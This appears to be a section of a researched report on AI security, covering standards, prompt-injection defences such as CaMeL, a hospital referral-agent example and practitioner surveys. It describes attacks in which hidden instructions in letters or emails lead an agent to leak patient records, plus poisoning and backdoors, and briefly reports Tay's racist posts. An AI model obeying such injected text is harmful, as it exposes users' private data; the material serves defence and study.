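A security measure can also avoid naming an architecture by describing the attacker instead. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND defined five security levels for companies that want to prevent theft of their models. A system at level 1 should stop amateurs, and one at level 5 should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

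The levels specify the attacker's resources fairly precisely. A level 2 attacker is roughly one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000. A level 3 attacker is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. These figures don't depend on whether the stolen model is a transformer, and a company can use the levels to decide how much protection it needs.

The security levels are much harder to audit, because an assessor can't have an intelligence agency attempt a theft. Nevo and colleagues therefore attached a list of recommended measures to each level, which an auditor would check in practice. The lists will need revision as attack methods improve, and $10,000 may buy a much stronger attack once AI tools can do more of the work. The levels also cover only the theft of weights, so a company could reach level 5 and still run an agent that follows instructions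 in a stranger's email.

### An attempt to score the gaps

Vague wording is a common complaint about AI standards, and Madhavan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They looked for recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written.

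The researchers found 136 concerns and rated each for probability and severity. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection, mostly the more serious concerns, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three experts accepted. Agreement among the researchers was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Across the three documents, 60 of the concerns identified in the study came from processes that lacked necessary detail and 33 from ambiguous wording. Together these make up 68% of the total. NIST's framework, for example, does not define "acceptable limits" or specify when a system "exceeds risk tolerances".

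The scores are less reliable. Madhavan and colleagues define a "compliance-security gap" as the share of concerns that are high or extremely high risk. The next table shows this share, recalculated from the counts in their discussion of each document.

| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high risk | Recalculated gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23%, elsewhere 56.41% |
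| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |

On these counts the three documents are almost identical, and the ICO toolkit no longer appears to do poorly. Different cut-offs for "high risk" might explain some of the discrepancy. One table in the study also swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI.

The name of the score is misleading too. Madhavan and colleagues describe the reported 80% as the share of high-risk concerns that the ICO toolkit leaves unresolved, but they calculated it only from the problems they found, without counting the risks that each document handles well. They also acknowledge that none of the three documents is a security standard, and say they chose them because organisations treat them as security standards.

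One recommendation is to make requirements more specific and prescriptive. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) goes further and proposes rules that a computer can apply. It argues that frameworks such as NIST's offer no reproducible way to turn evidence into a verdict. Under its rules, two assessors with the same evidence would reach the same answer. But the rules follow MITRE's ATLAS, a list of attack techniques, so someone would have to revise them as the list grew. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for standards that organisations can measure themselves against and that also keep up with changing threats, though a single clause can rarely do both.

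### Measures outside the model

The security measures that carry over best between architectures control what surrounds the model, such as its files, its connections and the record of what it did, so they do not depend on how the model behaves.

Least privilege limits the damage an attack can do even when it completely fools the model. An assistant that cannot open the payroll files cannot leak them, whatever instructions it reads. The measure is less effective when an attack uses permissions the system needs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using one such defence in companies, gives the example of an agent with permission to send email. An injected prompt can make it send sensitive data in a plausible message.

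Digital signatures and published hashes both help protect a file of weights against tampering, whatever the model's architecture. Signatures give stronger protection, because an attacker who controls the download page may be able to replace the hash along with the file, but would need the developer's secret key to forge a signature. Neither check shows that the original model was safe, since a developer can sign a model that already contains a backdoor.

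ETSI requires operators to "log system and user actions". The requirement fits any architecture because it does not specify which actions. A useful chatbot log might contain the prompts and answers. For an agent, investigators also need each tool call, its contents and the documents the agent had read beforehand. An operator who added tools but kept the chatbot's log format might pass a careless audit but would be unable to reconstruct an attack. Logs also collect sensitive data in one place, so they need protection too.

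The same security measure can need different settings for different models. ETSI asks for "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential. One such protection is a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying it out would take about 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. Copying out a 20-gigabyte model at the same rate would take less than six hours.

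The appropriate limit also depends on the service. If each reader of a chatbot's answers needs about 200 bytes per second, a limit of one megabyte per second is enough for 5,000 people at once. An image generator would reach the same limit with roughly one picture a second. A standard could require such a limit for every architecture, but it could not sensibly set one number for all of them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

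None of these measures stops an agent from misusing a permission it needs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model. It argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system around it should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action, and it describes six ways to do this.

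| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause the wrong listed action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
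| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt the text that passes between them |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence whatever summary remains |

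The patterns make agents less useful. In one of the ten case studies, a programming agent receives only a strictly formatted description of outside code, with method names limited to perhaps 30 characters. That leaves little room for a hidden instruction, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess the case studies by argument, not experiment, so they don't measure how much usefulness is lost with each pattern. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model.

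#### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which puts the code pattern into practice. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from outside text when the program needs it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each piece of data with its source and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks the tags against a security policy.

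Suppose a user asks the agent to send a document to a colleague whose address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who edits the notes can substitute another address. The program will still try to send the document, but the interpreter can detect that the address came from an untrusted source and that the recipient is not allowed to read the document. It can then block the call or ask the user.

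On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for a system with no defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Somebody has to write its policies, and users who receive many requests for approval may start to approve them without reading. CaMeL does not stop an attacker from making a summary false, because a false summary needs no forbidden action.

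*Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so a company can use it with a model whose internals it cannot inspect. A new model would not invalidate the guarantee, though it might write worse programs. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

#### A proof and its conditions

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows more exactly when such a design works. It compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the reference agent. For example, an assistant may have permission to send its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar then adds no leak, because an honest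 request would have obtained it too, but an injection that obtains a password reset code does add one.

The main theorem requires software outside the model to permanently remove every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the moment the agent first reads untrusted text. Any plan fixed in advance is then secure in this sense, whichever instructions the model follows. Dongol checked the proof by computer. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call, that when the model follows an injection does not depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their exact timing.

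An agent should lose its ability to send messages before it reads an email that could contain an injection. If it loses that ability only after reading the email and then a secret, the injection can make it send the secret before then. Removing the ability after the email but before the secret is still too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session. An auditor could check this order in the software without testing the model.

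Human approval needs similar precision. If a user's approval lets the agent send one message with any content, an injection can make the agent send private data. If the user approves the exact message, the agent can send only that message. Even then, an attacker who can measure when the message arrives may learn whether the private data matches the approved message.

The guarantee can make an agent less useful, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a letter cannot answer it. Dongol notes that software which blocks every action would count as secure under this definition, so a buyer has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

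The theorem covers a very wide range of model behaviour but a narrow range of systems. It excludes groups of agents, tools such as search engines whose replies depend on the query, and attacks that cause harm without leaking anything. It also excludes the many agents whose model chooses every step as it goes. A standard could therefore require this design for any model architecture, but only for systems that can set their plan in advance.

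### Example: a hospital's referral assistant

A hospital starts with a chatbot for the staff who handle referrals. They paste in a letter from a family doctor, the chatbot looks up the patient's record, and it suggests a clinic. A year later the hospital turns the chatbot into an agent that reads letters as they arrive, books appointments and emails the doctor's practice.

An attacker can send a false referral letter with hidden instructions to target either the chatbot or the agent. The instructions might tell the chatbot to put details from the record into the address of an image. The staff member's browser would send those details to the attacker when it tried to load the image. With the agent, the attacker can simply ask for the record by email.

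The hospital wants to prevent referral letters from causing the release of patients' records. The table gives that requirement in each of the three forms.

| Form | Requirement | What an auditor can check for the chatbot | What an auditor can check for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Text in a letter must not cause the release of a record to anyone not entitled to see it | Whether a set of attacks succeeds, judged from the answers on screen | Whether a set of attacks succeeds, judged from every email, booking and other tool call |
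| Process | Before release and after any change to the model, data or tools, staff must analyse who could attack the system, have independent testers try, and record who accepted the remaining risk | Whether the analysis, test report and decision exist and cover pasted letters | Whether staff repeated all of this when they added email and booking |
| Technique | Software must remove links and images from every answer before it appears on screen | Whether links and images in sample answers disappear | The same, but the result says nothing about email |

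The outcome requirement remains correct after the change, but the auditor has more work to do and never gets a conclusive result. The process requirement also still applies, and it makes the hospital re-examine the system at the right moment. An auditor can confirm that staff did the analysis but needs expertise to judge whether they did it well.

The technique requirement works for the chatbot but fails after the change, without any visible sign. The software still removes every link and image, so the hospital would still pass, but the agent could send a whole record by email.

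The hospital can make a technique requirement more durable by placing the check where data leaves the system. The requirement could read, "Software outside the model shall block any message containing patient data unless it goes to the practice registered for that patient." An auditor can check this without tricking the model, by running a test program that takes the model's place and tries to send forbidden messages. A second auditor who repeats the test should get the same result. The test still works if the hospital replaces the model, although the software still has to recognise patient data reliably.

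The rule would not stop a letter from persuading the agent to mark a healthy patient as urgent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a medical chatbot that passes patients' symptoms to a doctor, and suggest a structured form with no free text. In the hospital, a model without tools could turn each letter into a patient number, a specialty from a list and one of three levels of urgency. This form would block hidden instructions, but it would also drop useful details, such as a note that the patient is deaf and needs an interpreter. Staff would still have to review urgent bookings, because a dishonest sender could falsely claim that a case was urgent, just as they could in a paper letter.

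The hospital may later let the agent exchange messages with an agent at another hospital. The rule about registered practices would then block legitimate transfers of records, and staff would be under pressure to add exceptions. The form covers only letters, so it would not help with the new messages. The process requirement would oblige the hospital to analyse and test the new connection before using it.

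## What do practitioners know and do about AI security?

Since about 2020, researchers have been asking people who build machine-learning systems about attacks on those systems. In the early studies, many practitioners had never heard of the main attacks, and very few had defences designed for machine learning. More recent research on agents found developers who deliberately limit what an agent can do but still give security lower priority than correct answers. Most samples are small and consist of volunteers, so the percentages describe the respondents and not the whole profession.

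### Knowledge of attacks

In the first study of this kind, Microsoft's *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person who secured the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. Only five organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer about protection, 22 said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, apparently because it includes three government bodies that gave no clear answer, but both shares are close to 90%. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity and none was a start-up, so industry as a whole was probably less prepared than these figures suggest.

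Knowledge was also patchy among individuals. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, analysed an online questionnaire that 83 practitioners completed between July and October 2020. The questionnaire described four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and 24% of respondents had heard of none of them. About 65% considered it important to secure their models, but they knew hardly more than the others. The correlation between how important respondents considered security and how much they knew about it was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Years of experience with machine learning correlated more strongly with knowledge (0.36), while a higher degree made no measurable difference.

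Respondents were unpaid and knew from the introduction that the survey was about security and privacy awareness. It therefore probably attracted people interested in the subject, in which case 24% is too low. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, reduced this bias by advertising paid interviews on a freelancing site without mentioning security. Nearly half of the 21 data scientists and engineers they interviewed did not know about attacks on machine learning. Some of the others confused adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks, with generative adversarial networks, a way of training models.

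The two results are not directly comparable, because recognising an attack from a description is easier than explaining the subject unprompted. Freelancers may also know less than employees of large companies with their own security specialists. Mink and colleagues studied what prevents people from using defences and do not present their figures as estimates for all practitioners.

People may also exaggerate their concern in a survey. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, checked for this by including an invented attack in a questionnaire for 139 practitioners. In this attack, a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Some practitioners rated it highly relevant, but the group as a whole rated it well below the real attacks, so most seem to have understood what they were rating.

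In this sample, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning and 34.5% knowledge of security. Only 17.3% reported knowledge of machine learning, security and attacks on machine learning. People who already knew about such attacks tended to be more concerned about them. Learning about the attacks may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to read about them.

### Measures in use

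Practitioners can have a defence in place without thinking of it as one. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners. Thirteen mentioned a defence, and all 13 named an ordinary one, such as encryption, passwords or sandboxing (running a program where it cannot affect the rest of the system). Defences specific to machine learning came up in eight interviews, but developers had often built them in as a normal step in preparing the model and did not connect them with security. A developer who doesn't know that a data-cleaning step also removes poisoned examples might drop that step to save time.

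Nine of the 15 believed that techniques they already used would protect them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) warns that people who do not distinguish machine learning security from ordinary IT security may expect too much of established measures. For example, a password that keeps strangers out of the training server does not stop the company's own program from collecting a poisoned example from the web.

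Only one of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed had put a specific defence in place. Almost none had tested a model with attacks before release, and none reported monitoring a model in use for signs of attack. They did test and monitor their software in other ways, so they were familiar with testing and monitoring in general.

In a 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked about seven broader measures, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. Organisations had more of these measures if someone had already circumvented one of their AI systems, if they expected to become a target, or if they had used machine learning for longer. Organisation size made no significant difference. Companies may therefore add many of these measures only after an incident, although companies with more measures may also be better at noticing incidents.

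There is less evidence about particular sectors. Respondents from IT security companies rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) as more relevant than other respondents did. Respondents in healthcare were no more worried than others about membership inference, even though a hospital's training data may contain patients' records. These groups had only 15 and 18 members, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

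#### Official surveys

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a telephone survey of businesses and published the results in May as *AI cyber security survey* (2024). According to Stedman, writing for the polling company, interviewers reached 350 businesses in seven sectors that were likely to use AI heavily or formed part of critical national infrastructure, so the sample does not represent British business in general. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* treats AI-specific measures separately from general cyber security. Without that separation, a company with good passwords and backups could appear to have secured its models.

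The pollster, IFF Research (2025), describes "a significant gap between usage and protective measures". This is consistent with the interview studies, but those interviews took place before most companies had agents, and IFF Research was presenting its own project.

More recent official evidence is mostly about cyber security in general. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, concludes from the UK's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025/26 that new risks from AI are emerging faster than security practices can keep up. In that survey, 43% of responding businesses reported a breach, but this figure covers every kind of breach, so it can't show how often AI systems are attacked.

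*AI Security Priorities* cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to have a significant effect on cybersecurity in the coming year and 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI. The gap between these figures doesn't directly measure neglect, because some of the 66% were probably thinking of criminals who use AI, a threat that a company may expect even if it runs no AI systems itself. The 37% is more informative, though a process could be anything from a one-page form to months of testing.

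### Divided responsibility

Machine-learning staff often believe that security is somebody else's job. One engineer in the study by Mink and colleagues considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Practitioners said they mainly learned what a project, a client or a compliance course required. Those requirements almost never covered attacks on models, partly because the clients and managers who set them did not know about such attacks either. Company security courses taught staff to use safe passwords and spot phishing.

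Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts expected popular machine-learning libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to be secure against these attacks. The analysts were used to ordinary software and assumed that large companies such as Google and Facebook had tested what they released. Ten of the 28 organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to an attack on a model, and had little information about what was happening inside machine-learning systems.

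Each group's assumption can seem reasonable to that group. At the bank whose assistant looks up documents, the security team protects the servers and checks who can log in. The machine-learning engineers measure how often the answers are correct. Branch staff edit the documents and may not know that a model reads them. If someone hides an instruction in one of the documents, all three groups can do their usual work well without looking for it.

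Mink and colleagues found this kind of separation in practice. It was unclear who was responsible for defending models, machine-learning and security teams had little contact, and even machine-learning teams working on different stages of the same system were isolated from one another. ETSI's division of duties by role helps settle which company is responsible for what, but when one company holds several of the roles, its managers still have to decide which team does the work.

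The exception among the 21 was a data scientist at a defence agency. This participant had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security, and had worked on a task that explicitly required attention to attacks. Clients had often not asked for this, so the team enforced it and had to persuade data suppliers that the attacks were real. Regular contact with adversaries could plausibly explain the difference, though one case cannot establish a cause.

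Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, looked for a related pattern among 12 professionals. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background showed no significant link. The statistical evidence is very weak. The p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real link, were 0.017 and 0.035 for two questions about security, and 0.101 and 0.056 for two about machine learning. A common correction for the six comparisons the researchers made would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither security result meets. The researchers also recruited some of the participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so despite its publication date the study adds little about the current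 generation of agents.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agent developers often delegate security to a language model through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who cannot fully assess the risks. A developer might write "never reveal confidential information" in the system prompt and rely on it, although an injected instruction may override it. A user who has to approve an agent's actions may not recognize an attack.

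### Studies of agents and red-teaming

The best recent evidence on companies' practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined a survey with in-depth interviews about agents already in use. Security and privacy consistently ranked below the quality and correctness of the agents' output. According to the study, this is partly because 52.2% of the systems served the company's own employees and many systems had human supervision.

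Internal use reduces some risks, because a stranger cannot open the agent and type instructions. But an employee's agent may still read text that strangers wrote. For example, anyone who can submit a complaint can put text into an internal database of customer complaints. In the same survey, 89.7% of systems took in information from databases and 65.5% took in users' input in real time, though these figures are based on fewer than 30 answers.

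Some interviewed teams made sensible design choices. One built a layer of simplified functions between the agent and the company's live systems, so the agent could call only those functions and could not see how the systems worked. Another gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, so a junior employee could not use it to open files reserved for managers. A healthcare team relied on standard data handling and on contracts that forbade model providers from training on its users' data. These contracts protect privacy but do not stop an attacker from misleading the agent.

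These measures work outside the model, where defences last longest. Their use is an improvement on what Kumar and colleagues and Mink and colleagues found, but nobody has asked a comparable group the same questions, so it is hard to say how much practice has changed. Teams that already run agents in production are also likely to be more capable than average. In 2025, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* still described practitioners' awareness as generally low, but it relied on earlier research, including the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, so it is not new evidence.

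Many developers now use red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The practice has clearly spread since 2020, when Kumar and colleagues could name only Facebook as having a team for attacking AI systems. However, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of such tests, and that some researchers fear they may be partly for show. If a survey asks only whether companies use red-teaming, a company that spends an afternoon typing offensive questions into a chatbot could give the same answer as one that hires specialists to attack its agent for a month.

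Researchers also have trouble reaching the people who do this work in companies. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) drew on 22 interviews with people about datasets and articles they had published, and some of them were students. According to the paper, red-teaming in industry is often confidential, which limits opportunities to observe it. *Organization Matters* (2025) examined how organisations affect red-teamers, but at least five of the 15 people in its main set of interviews were university researchers. Academic red-teamers can publish their methods and choose their targets, so their experience may differ a good deal from that of an employee with a release date to meet.

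### Is it reasonable to ignore academic attacks?

Practitioners who ignore attacks on machine learning may have good reason to, since few report having experienced one. In Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 respondents (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five (3.6% of all respondents) described something the researchers could identify as an attack on machine learning. The other 19 gave no usable details or described data breaches and ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

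Even some of the five cases are doubtful. Two involved errors in image recognition by autonomous vehicles, and the respondents were not sure the errors had been caused deliberately. In a third, job applicants adapted their applications to suit a recruitment system. The clearest case of poisoning needed no advanced technique. Workers who labelled training data for a partner company feared that automation would replace them, so they delayed or sabotaged the labels.

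Five cases among 139 practitioners would be consistent with a true share of about 1.5% to 8% if the sample were random. It was not random, and nine people the researchers contacted declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject, had no experience of it or thought it irrelevant to their field.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that companies can ignore some attacks and need specially hardened models only in some deployments. One of its examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter and began to post racist messages after users fed it similar material. The users needed no mathematical attack, and a company could prevent a repeat by not retraining its model on strangers' messages.

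#### What attackers can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether academic research makes realistic assumptions about attackers. It compared the assumptions in published attacks with 271 practitioners' answers about what outsiders could see or change in their AI systems.

| Attack | Common assumption in research | What practitioners reported |
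|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) | Fewer than 11% took that share of their data from public sources |
| Backdoor through training data | The attacker alters 10–30% of the data (20 of 32 papers) | 4.7% let outsiders reach both the training data and the inputs to the finished model |
| Evasion with full knowledge | The attacker can see the model's weights | 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs |
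| Evasion through queries | The attacker sends 100–1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 4.8% set a limit in that range |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often "too generous with the attacker", but also that all six types of attack they examined are possible in practice. The mismatch in query numbers in the last row of the table is less reassuring than it first appears, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more. About 24% of respondents allowed at least that many, most of them without any limit.

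The study also weakens a common reason for dismissing poisoning. In the 2022 survey, respondents who called it irrelevant most often explained that outsiders could not reach the training data. In the 2023 survey, about 72% said outsiders could not reach their own training data, but roughly two in five of this group had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker could poison it without breaking into the company. Nearly half of all respondents also adapted models from outside suppliers, and those models could already contain a backdoor.

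Respondents who knew more about AI security did not restrict access to their systems more than others did. The researchers suggest that the business model, application or industry may matter more than knowledge. For example, a company that sells predictions through a website has to let strangers send queries, even if its engineers know a lot about model theft.

The researchers recruited people between April and July 2023 and did not send the questionnaire to those who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The sample therefore covers people who trained or adapted models better than it covers the larger group who now connect a finished model to documents and email.

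#### Incidents that nobody notices

Few attacks on AI systems have been reported, but others may have gone unnoticed. Mink and colleagues list several confirmed cases, including Tay. Attackers also poisoned VirusTotal's malware detection so that it classified harmless files as malicious, and deceived Ant Group's facial recognition to impersonate people in financial systems. The list may be short partly because companies do not look for such attacks. None of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored models for them, and an attack that changes a few predictions may look like an ordinary error.

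Whether a defence is worth buying depends on this unknown frequency. Grosse and colleagues point out that companies weigh the cost of a defence against the loss from an attack and its likelihood. If an attack would cost L, has a yearly probability p, and a defence would stop a share s of such attacks, the defence pays for itself when its yearly cost is below

s × p × L

Suppose an attack would cost a company €1 million and a defence would stop half of such attacks. If the probability of an attack is 1% a year, the company should spend no more than €5,000 a year on the defence. If it is 10%, the limit is €50,000. A company that does not monitor its models cannot tell which probability is closer to the truth. Its decision to buy no defence may still be right, but it is not an informed one.

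#### Prompt injection changes the argument

The case for ignoring academic attacks is strongest when they require access to a model's weights or a large share of its training data. Prompt injection requires neither, since anyone can send a message to an agent that reads email.

There is also more evidence that people use this attack. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Security Response Center considers indirect prompt injection one of the most prevalent techniques in real incidents. This does not show how many systems attackers reach, and the company's incidents may include weaknesses that researchers reported before any criminal used them. Still, a security team at a major supplier now handles these cases as part of its normal work, a large change from the five uncertain replies in 2022.

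*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan AI and several universities, analyses eleven real-world attacks on agents. It argues that developers could have prevented the attacks by applying established principles of systems security, and that they should treat the model as an untrusted component. The researchers chose the cases as representative examples, so the cases cannot show how common such attacks are. They do give companies a practical reason to restrict agents, even those companies that decide hardening the model itself is not worthwhile.

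The dispute about which attackers are realistic also applies to tests of agents. A practitioner could reasonably regard the success rates in Anthropic's coding stress test as too pessimistic for an ordinary business, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. But it would be unreasonable to assume that outsiders can't reach an agent that opens their emails.

Many of the reasons practitioners gave in 2022 for dismissing an attack were about their system as it was then, such as that outsiders could not reach the data or that an attacker had nothing to gain from the application. Those reasons can be sound for a model that forecasts sales from a company's own records, but not if a colleague later connects the model to an agent that reads suppliers' messages. The person who made the original judgement may never hear about the change.

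## How large is the shortage of AI security expertise?

No one seems to have published a count of the people who can secure an AI system, or of how many more employers need. Professional bodies, training organisations and recruiters publish figures on cybersecurity staff in general, and many of these now include "AI skills". The shortage is about 2,400 American job advertisements in nine months by one measure, and by another it affects the teams of 41% of security professionals surveyed worldwide.

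### Vacancies, skills needs and competence

Reports on the shortage often switch between four different things without making this clear. An unfilled post is a job that an employer has approved and budgeted for but not yet filled. A skills need is a skill that survey respondents say their team lacks. Competence is what people can do when tested. A workforce gap is an estimate of how many more people employers need than are available.

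Suppose a bank has eight security staff. Their manager thinks it needs twelve, has the budget for nine and is advertising the ninth job. In a survey, the manager says the team lacks AI skills. An outside tester then asks each of the eight to make the bank's AI assistant obey an instruction hidden in a document, and three succeed.

| Measure | Result for the bank | What could change it without making the bank safer |
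|---|---|---|
| Unfilled posts | 1 | The bank cancels the job to save money |
| Workforce gap | 4 | A new manager decides that ten people are enough |
| Skills need | AI | The manager decides that using a chatbot counts as an AI skill |
| Tested competence | 3 of 8 succeed | The tester sets an easier task |

The bank could also fill the ninth job with somebody who knows nothing about AI, which would remove the vacancy without meeting the need for AI skills.

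The large workforce surveys are based on people's answers about skills, not on tests, though some employers do their own testing. In *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), a survey by the American training organisation SANS, 49% of employers assessed candidates' skills when hiring, 31% used practice networks or hacking contests, and 64% relied on certificates. The survey does not report how many people passed the tests or whether the tests covered attacks on AI.

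### The abandoned workforce gap

ISC2, a non-profit membership body that sells security certifications, used to estimate the workforce gap in its yearly study. It compared the number of working professionals with the number that participants said their organisations required "to properly secure themselves". ISC2 (2025) published no estimate, because respondents in 2024 and 2025 had said they needed critical skills more than additional staff.

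The survey method also had a weakness. A manager can say that the bank needs twelve people without having to find the money for them. Three of the four positions the bank is missing are not vacancies, because nobody has offered to pay for them. An estimate built from such answers measures what security staff would like to have, which may be useful to know, but it is a poor guide to how many jobs a newly trained person could apply for.

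People have nevertheless described the gap as a count of vacancies. In *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), SANS's chief of research, Rob T. Lee, complained that the industry had been "running around saying there are millions of unfilled cybersecurity jobs". He wants employers to stop counting open positions and invest in the skills of the people they have.

This change of emphasis suits ISC2 and SANS commercially, since both sell training and certificates to people who already have jobs. It could still be correct, but an organisation that sells courses is likely to find a shortage of skills.

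### What security staff say they lack

ISC2 collected 16,029 responses online in July and August 2025. About a third came from the United States, and only 5% from junior staff. ISC2 does not explain in its description of the method how it recruited respondents. If many were ISC2 members or held its certificates, the sample would lean towards people who value formal qualifications.

In that study, 59% of respondents reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% in 2024, and 95% reported at least one need. AI was the most common need at 41%, followed by cloud security at 36%. In a random sample of this size, chance would shift the 59% by less than one percentage point, so it is unlikely to explain the 15-point rise. Changes in who answered, or in what people consider a significant need, could still explain part of it.

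Reports of staff shortages fell while reports of skills shortages rose. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024) reports that 67% of ISC2's respondents were short of staff in 2024. The declines reported for 2025 bring this to about 62%. Security professionals are unlikely to have lost that much skill in a year, so the work has probably become more demanding, or people have become more aware of what they do not know. Consistent with the first explanation, 21% of respondents said one cause was that their IT departments had adopted new technology before the organisation had the skills to secure it. The question covered all new technology, not only AI.

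These figures are no longer the latest, because ISC2 (2026) released its next study on 9 December 2026, with a headline about the uncertainty and opportunity that AI creates for the workforce.

SANS produced its report with GIAC, its certification body. Of the 947 people surveyed, 72% were security leaders, and the rest worked in human resources or had both roles. More than half of the respondents were in North America. The report describes them in some detail but, like the ISC2 study, does not explain how they were recruited.

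Respondents had to choose which was the greater challenge, gaps in their team's skills or an inability to hire enough people. Skills gaps received 60% of the answers and hiring 40%, compared with 52% and 48% a year earlier. In its press release, SANS presents this as 60% of organisations saying their teams "lack the right skills to defend against today's threats". The question does not support that wording, because even a respondent with an excellent and almost complete team had to pick one of the two answers.

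A separate question about the size of the skills gap is more informative. Of the organisations surveyed, 19% reported no gap and 33% reported a minor one. Another 35% lacked between 10% and 29% of the skills they needed, and 13% lacked more. By this measure, about half the organisations had a moderate or serious problem.

In the report, 27% of respondents also listed breaches among the effects of skills gaps. SANS calls these breaches a direct result of the gaps, but a survey cannot establish this, because a respondent may blame missing skills for a breach that had several causes.

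ISACA, a professional association that sells certifications for auditors and security managers, found that 55% of security teams were understaffed and 65% had unfilled positions (ISACA, 2025). Its survey had more than 3,800 respondents (*State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026*, 2025). The 65% is a share of organisations, not jobs, so a company with 200 security staff and one recent vacancy counts the same as one that has spent a year failing to fill its only security post.

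The 2026 edition has similar results for Europe, where 56% of respondents called their teams understaffed (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). More relevantly, 71% of organisations had never rehearsed their response to an AI incident, and only 3% had mature written procedures for one. An organisation may skip rehearsals because it has no experts, or because nobody has asked it to rehearse.

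### One label for two kinds of work

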